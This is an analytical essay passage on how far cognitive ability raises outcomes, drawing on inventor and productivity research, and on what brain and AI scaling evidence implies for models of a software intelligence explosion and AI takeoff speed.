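Researchers can use patents to study discovery in entire populations rather than in selected groups. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2017) linked Finnish patents to military test scores and family incomes. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and the effect of IQ was larger for inventing than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. The effect on inventing also held between brothers close in age, a comparison that removes many differences in upbringing.

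Ability was worth more to men whose fathers had higher incomes. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell and colleagues found something similar among American children. Children of parents in the top 1% of earners were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes. Mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, often in the same field.

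A child with a talent for invention may therefore gain little from it without contact with inventors. As with the chickadees, how much an increase in ability helps depends on the individual's circumstances.

### Why a few people produce so much

Scientific output varies far more than test scores do. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve.

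One explanation is that success depends on several factors whose effects multiply, so modest differences in ability, persistence and judgement can combine into very large differences in results. The physicist William Shockley proposed in 1957 that publishing a paper takes about eight skills, from choosing a good problem to responding to criticism. Someone who is 50% better at each would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

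Success can also lead to more success. A scientist who makes an early discovery attracts money, students and attention, which make a second discovery easier. Two people of equal ability can then end up with very different records because one was lucky early in their career.

Competition skews the distribution of rewards further. If two teams are working on the same problem and one finishes a day earlier, that team gets nearly all the credit, even though the world has the discovery only one day sooner. Prizes and citations can therefore overstate how much a little extra ability contributes to knowledge. They can also understate it when nobody else would have made the discovery for decades.

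Pay, prestige and discovery can each have a different relationship to cognitive ability, even among the same people. Pay depends on bargaining, on the industry someone enters and on how many customers they can reach, and many very able people accept lower pay to do research. Prestige attaches mainly to occupations, so it can't rise much once someone has entered the most respected one, however good they are at it. Discovery has no such ceiling, but credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first.

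### Chollet's challenge

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet uses the careers of very intelligent people to argue against rapid self-improvement in AI. He accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 will generally do better than someone with an IQ of 70, but argues that the benefits stall at higher levels. The physicist Richard Feynman and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reportedly had IQs in the 120s, the same range as many mediocre scientists. Chollet estimates that 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, and asks how many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

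A list of famous scientists with IQs in the 120s is almost no evidence about the benefits of a higher IQ, because it doesn't account for how many more people score in that range. On a scale with an SD of 15, about 12,000 of the world's 8 billion people should score above 170, while some 650 million should score between 120 and 135. Even if each person in the first group were 1,000 times as likely to make a great discovery, the second group would still make more than 50 times as many.

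The scores are weak evidence too. Feynman's score came from a school test, and people repeat such stories because the numbers are surprisingly low. An IQ of 170 occurs in one in 650,000 people, but test makers usually calibrate their tests on a few thousand. The study of precocious youth is much better evidence, and it contradicts Chollet up to an IQ of roughly 155, the highest level it covers. We don't know whether greater ability keeps bringing better outcomes above that level.

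In his reply to Chollet, published the same year, Yudkowsky compares humans with other primates. Human brains work much better than those of other primates in a vast range of environments, including many that our ancestors never encountered, such as the surface of the Moon. On this view, the differences between famous scientists cover too narrow a range to show what a mind well outside it could do. This is a fair objection to extending Chollet's plateau to AI. But it doesn't show that returns continue beyond the human range, and much of the human advantage over other primates comes from accumulated culture.

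Chollet also argues that a mind's circumstances limit what its intelligence can achieve. The research on inventors supports this claim. But the limit is not fixed, because able people can sometimes change their circumstances by moving, raising money or recruiting others.

### Tasks that nobody can do well

Some outcomes may be too unpredictable for greater ability to help much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading example because human players fall so far short of perfect play. They think that in many real tasks, trained people already perform nearly as well as chance allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

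A common way of scoring forecasts shows how such a limit works. The penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Part of a forecaster's average penalty is unavoidable, and only the rest depends on the forecaster. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still has an average penalty of 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22, so becoming perfect would reduce it by only 0.01.

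AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

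Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far against teams of professionals, though the Cup result counts against it. AI and the professionals should stay roughly level if both are near the limit that chance allows, but AI should soon pull ahead if it was only passing the professionals' level as it improved. Two seasons of near-equality are too few to tell which is happening.

The limit also isn't fixed, because *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster with ordinary polls may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning, while one with better polls may give the same candidate 95%. The better polls would lower the unavoidable penalty from 0.21 to about 0.05. Part of what looks like chance is missing information, which a more capable forecaster might find or work out.

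In some systems, better information brings diminishing returns. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If they double every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days, and reducing it to a tenth adds less than a week. The returns are logarithmic because of how errors grow in the atmosphere, regardless of the mind or computer making the forecast.

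A small advantage can still be very valuable if someone can use it many times. A gambler who wins 52% of even bets will barely notice the advantage in one evening, but after 10,000 bets of the same size should have about 400 more wins than losses and is almost certain to be ahead. Many important tasks don't require forecasts at all. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and an engineer who can't predict which of ten designs will work can often build and test all ten.

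## What the biological evidence can tell a model of AI takeoff

Progress in AI research is the outcome that matters most for takeoff speed, because it is how a capable AI could help produce a more capable one. Several teams have now quantified this feedback loop, but very few of their numbers are based on data from brains.

### The feedback condition

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods, while the number of computer chips stays the same. Better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the work gets harder. Forecasters call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

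They use a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles software, and slows if *r* is below 1.

The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes a year. When *r* is 2, each doubling of software takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes 0.71 times as long. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so even a doubled workforce needs twice as long.

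| Doubling of software | *r* = 2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 192 months |

Five doublings improve software 32-fold. They take less than three years in the first case and 31 years in the second.

These figures assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and compete for computers to run experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, allows for this with the formula

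next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)),

where *p* is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their central estimate of *p* is 0.3. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling then takes 3% less time than the last, and with an *r* of 0.9 it takes 2% more. After ten doublings, progress would be 1.4 times as fast as at the start in the first case and 0.8 times as fast in the second. The threshold at 1 matters a great deal in the long run but much less over the first few doublings.

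### Three estimates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Eth and Davidson reduce this estimate to six months to allow for later stages of development, such as fine-tuning. They conclude that software probably improved faster than research effort grew, which puts *r* above 1.

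Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. They use values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In about 60% of their simulations, AI makes more than three years' worth of progress, measured at the recent rate, within a year. In about 20%, it makes more than ten years' worth in that time. They describe the model as a rough calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

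The 60% result depends less on feedback than it seems. Forethought assumes that software has recently supplied half of AI progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. To fit that into one year, software would have to improve six times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to speed up software research 2- to 32-fold immediately, before any feedback, and their assumptions give a 60% chance that this first jump exceeds sixfold. Ten years of AI progress in one year would require a 20-fold speed-up. The first jump has a 17% chance of being that large, and the simulations give 18%.

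After the first jump, progress accelerates in some simulations and slows in others, so over a year the effects roughly cancel out. Feedback matters more for short bursts. Three years of progress in four months requires an 18-fold speed-up. The first jump alone provides this in only 21% of simulations, but 41% achieve it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions whether more researchers can always replace better ones. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits *r* into capability returns, which describe how fast AI takes over research tasks that only humans could do, and efficiency returns, which describe how fast AI gets more work out of each unit of compute on tasks it can already do.

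An explosion requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need humans slow overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't keep pace.

| Kind of return | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
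| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

The estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, the ratio of the logarithms of two annual growth rates, about 2.5-fold for AI efficiency and about 2.4-fold for research staff. It is sensitive to the first figure. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite algorithmic gains of threefold to sixfold a year, mostly in training, which would give returns of 1.3 and 2.1. Efficiency progress accounts for 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

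The capability estimate relies on AI time horizons measured by the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled human. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. Ord (2026) cautions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon would show only that an AI never fails at the kinds of task in METR's test, and research also needs skills that the test may not cover.

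### Delays and ceilings

When *r* stays above 1, the standard equations predict infinite progress by a certain date. Nobody expects that to happen, and Ord shows that a high *r* is not enough even in the mathematics. The generation time, Ord's term for the time it takes to get from one AI to a better successor, must also shrink towards zero quickly enough.

Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if designing and making a chip always takes at least a month, at most 12 rounds of improvement fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount of speed.

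Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. That could still be dangerous, because a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

AI progress could level off at several different limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each limit progress before that point, and an intelligence explosion could stall at any of these limits.

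Forethought builds a ceiling into its model by lowering *r* steadily as software approaches it. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in powers of ten, and progress then starts to slow. That happens after software has improved tenfold if the ceiling is 6 powers of ten away, about 70-fold if it is 11, and about 460-fold if it is 16.

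Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels nobody has reached. A measured *r* above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but how *r* changes also matters.

### What biology can inform

| Input to a takeoff model | Biological evidence | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ability gained from scale at a fixed design | Brain size and test scores within species | Gives a slope near human brain size |
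| Value of abler researchers over more researchers | Human careers, papers and patents | Useful, but says nothing about brains |
| Room above the human level | Physical limits on brains, differences between people | Suggests there is room, but not how much |
| How fast ideas get harder to find | None that transfers | – |
| Limits from experiments, chips and training time | None | – |

The hominin brain improved through a long series of changes, but those changes arose from random mutation. Engineers look for improvements deliberately, so how quickly useful mutations run out is weak evidence of how quickly engineers will run out of ideas.

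The value of more capable researchers affects *r* directly. Forethought's estimate starts with computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then double this figure, because more efficient training can also produce more capable AIs, which are worth more than extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a multiplier of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. After several other adjustments, Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of *r* is 1.2. With the same adjustments, a multiplier of 1.7 would give about 1.0, and 2.5 would give about 1.5.

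Evidence about people could therefore raise the central estimate from the threshold to well above it. But productivity differences between people are hard to interpret. Research output is heavy-tailed partly because early success attracts money and students.

Brain data could help estimate how much ability increases with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra standard deviation (SD) of ability doubles a researcher's output. Redwood Research estimates from AI models that ability rises by 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, each doubling of compute would raise output per AI researcher by 28%. At the corrected brain rate of 1.8 to 2.7 SD, the increase would be 45 to 75%. In both cases, ability rises only with the logarithm of compute, but research output rises as a power of compute, so logarithmic growth in ability is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

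### Is the human brain undertrained?

Biology enters Forethought's model most directly through the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human learns with the equivalent of 10^24 calculations over a lifetime, and that the first AI to automate AI research will need 100 to a million times as many. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than a person does:

- more training data for a brain of that size (a gain of 10- to 100,000-fold)
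- more relevant and better-explained data (at least 9-fold, and up to 3,000-fold)
- freedom from physical constraints such as slow signals (3- to 100-fold)
- combining the best of the variation found among people (3- to 10-fold)
- better learning algorithms (3- to 30-fold)
- better coordination between minds (3- to 10-fold).

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 orders of magnitude in case some of the gains overlap.

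The largest item assumes that brains follow a scaling law for language models, in which the best model for a given amount of compute is trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses. A person who takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years gets only about 10^9 pieces, far fewer than 20 per synapse.

Research on brain size can help test whether the law applies to brains. If it did, a brain so short of data should gain almost nothing from extra size. With the law's published constants, limited size would add about 0.007 to the error and limited data about 1.2, so a brain 10% larger would reduce their sum by about 0.02%. Yet siblings with larger brains do score higher, and genetic studies also suggest that size has a real effect.

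Either brains follow a different law or people take in far more than one piece of data a second. The second explanation seems likely, given how much the eyes alone transmit. In both cases, the 100,000-fold gain at the top of the range looks too high. This is a reason to favour the lower half of Forethought's range, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is close, because the other items don't depend on that law.

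### From brains to AI systems

The biggest difference between a brain and an AI is that an AI can be copied. A company that trains an unusually able AI can run as many copies as its chips allow. In an example from Forethought, a million-fold rise in effective compute turns 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million far more able ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Much of that gain comes from the number of AIs and their speed, which brain-size data don't measure.

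A larger model takes more compute to run, so an AI developer can run fewer copies of it on the same chips. Guppies bred for large brains face a similar trade-off, because they have smaller broods. But the developer can choose between size and number again for each task, running one large model on a hard proof and thousands of small ones on routine code.

Developers also change the design and the training data as they scale up models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of these two changes by combining model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In their small-scale tests, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, both without a larger model. The closest biological counterpart to better data is culture, which gives each child a better selection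 of things to learn, and comparisons of brain size leave culture out.

Developers also select AIs directly for usefulness, whereas evolution selected hominins for reproductive success. The pace of change in hominins may therefore reflect what evolution was selecting for rather than how hard it is to improve a mind.

There are reasons to expect some similarity between brains and neural networks. Both learn by adjusting the strengths of very many connections, and their estimated gains in ability per tenfold increase in compute agree within a factor of about two. That agreement is only mild support, because choosing a different curve could change the brain estimate severalfold.

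### Direct evidence from AI

Forecasters can now look at how AI models themselves have improved. One measure is a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, at the end of pretraining (the first stage of training). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

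*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

AI systems that speed up research could explain the change, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused compute at once. This is consistent with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) reports that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.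 Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index, while o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Similarly, two people with equally large brains can differ greatly in what they have learned to do.

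Capability indices don't show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, around when reasoning models appeared.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that began that year, points out that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's by a similar amount in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, the later break is weak evidence that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

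*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the corresponding curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, and loss falls over time there too. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

Recent AI progress combines gains from scale with gains from design. Forethought assumes that each has supplied about half. Genewein and colleagues put growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, alongside threefold to sixfold gains from better algorithms. Brain-size studies estimate the return to scale when the design stays the same, so they apply directly only to the gains from scale. They are also somewhat relevant to the gains from design, because a better algorithm can have the same effect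 as more compute.

Calculating *r* from any of these records also requires knowing how much research effort produced each gain, including the effort AI now supplies. Tadepalli notes that companies report different statistics on how much AI speeds up their research, and that it isn't clear which ones matter most.

### How much weight biology keeps

Biology deserves very little weight in estimates of *r*. None of the six inputs to Tadepalli's calculation comes from a brain, and Forethought's *r* starts from computer vision. If a forecaster gives the brain data a fifth of the weight when estimating the ability gained per tenfold increase in compute, the estimate rises from 1.2 SD to about 1.4 SD. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data on AI would narrow the range far more than biology would.

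The AI record also covers a much wider range of scale. People's brain volumes span about half a doubling, while developers have increased compute tenfold several times.

Biology once provided the best argument that minds could exceed the human level, because slow cells, limited food and a narrow birth canal constrained the evolution of the human brain. AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, which is more direct evidence, at least for mathematics. The biological argument still matters for abilities that are hard to score automatically, which are harder to train with reinforcement learning.

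Brains remain useful for testing general claims about minds. Forethought, for example, applies a scaling law to people, and data on people can contradict that claim. Such data can also contradict theories in which ability stops rising with size, or in which a larger network is useless without a longer education.

### Reading the biology as support for a fast takeoff

The best biological case for a fast takeoff starts by comparing brains that differ least in design. Siblings with larger brains score higher on cognitive tests on average, and nobody has shown that the benefit levels off within the human range. Food, birth and long childhoods may have kept brains from growing further, but none of these limits a data centre. If so, brains stopped growing while more scale was still useful, and AI developers can continue to scale.

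Even among people in the top 1% of ability, higher ability goes with more patents and doctorates. More capable AI researchers should therefore be more productive than extra copies of weaker ones run on the same compute, which raises *r*. If the human brain is also far from the best possible design, the ceiling is distant and *r* stays above 1 for longer.

An AI also starts with most of what people have written down, so each gain in ability could pay off almost immediately.

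The argument's weak point is that it extrapolates a slope measured across brains that differ by 10 or 20% to increases of a thousandfold or more. Also, if brains stopped getting larger because the extra fitness no longer justified the extra food, the next doubling in size might have added a lot of ability or very little.

### Reading the biology as support for a slow takeoff

The case for a slow takeoff rests on how little large brains achieved by themselves. For most of its history, our species had brains of modern size but lived by hunting and gathering. Technology advanced quickly only after knowledge, population and trade had built up. If a lack of thinking rarely held back progress, adding much more thinking may help less than the models assume.

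Forethought's simplest estimate of the initial speed-up in AI progress depends heavily on the weight given to thinking relative to experiments. Forethought assumes that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that thinking and experiments have equal weight in research. Progress then speeds up about 15-fold. If thinking has a weight of one quarter instead of one half, the same AI workforce speeds up progress only about fourfold, which is less than the sixfold speed-up needed to fit three years of AI progress into one.

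Brain size explains only about 6% of the differences in ability among people. AI developers would have to discover equivalents of whatever explains the rest, and those discoveries may get harder to make. Accumulated culture, the largest human advantage over chimpanzees, is already in the training data, so AI can't gain it again.

But early human history is an imperfect guide to AI research. Hunter-gatherers lived in small groups without writing, and most of them weren't trying to invent anything. An AI company has thousands of chips for experiments and can test many software changes in hours. Data on how its researchers' speed changes when they get more AI help or less compute would show whether the weight on thinking is closer to a quarter or a half.
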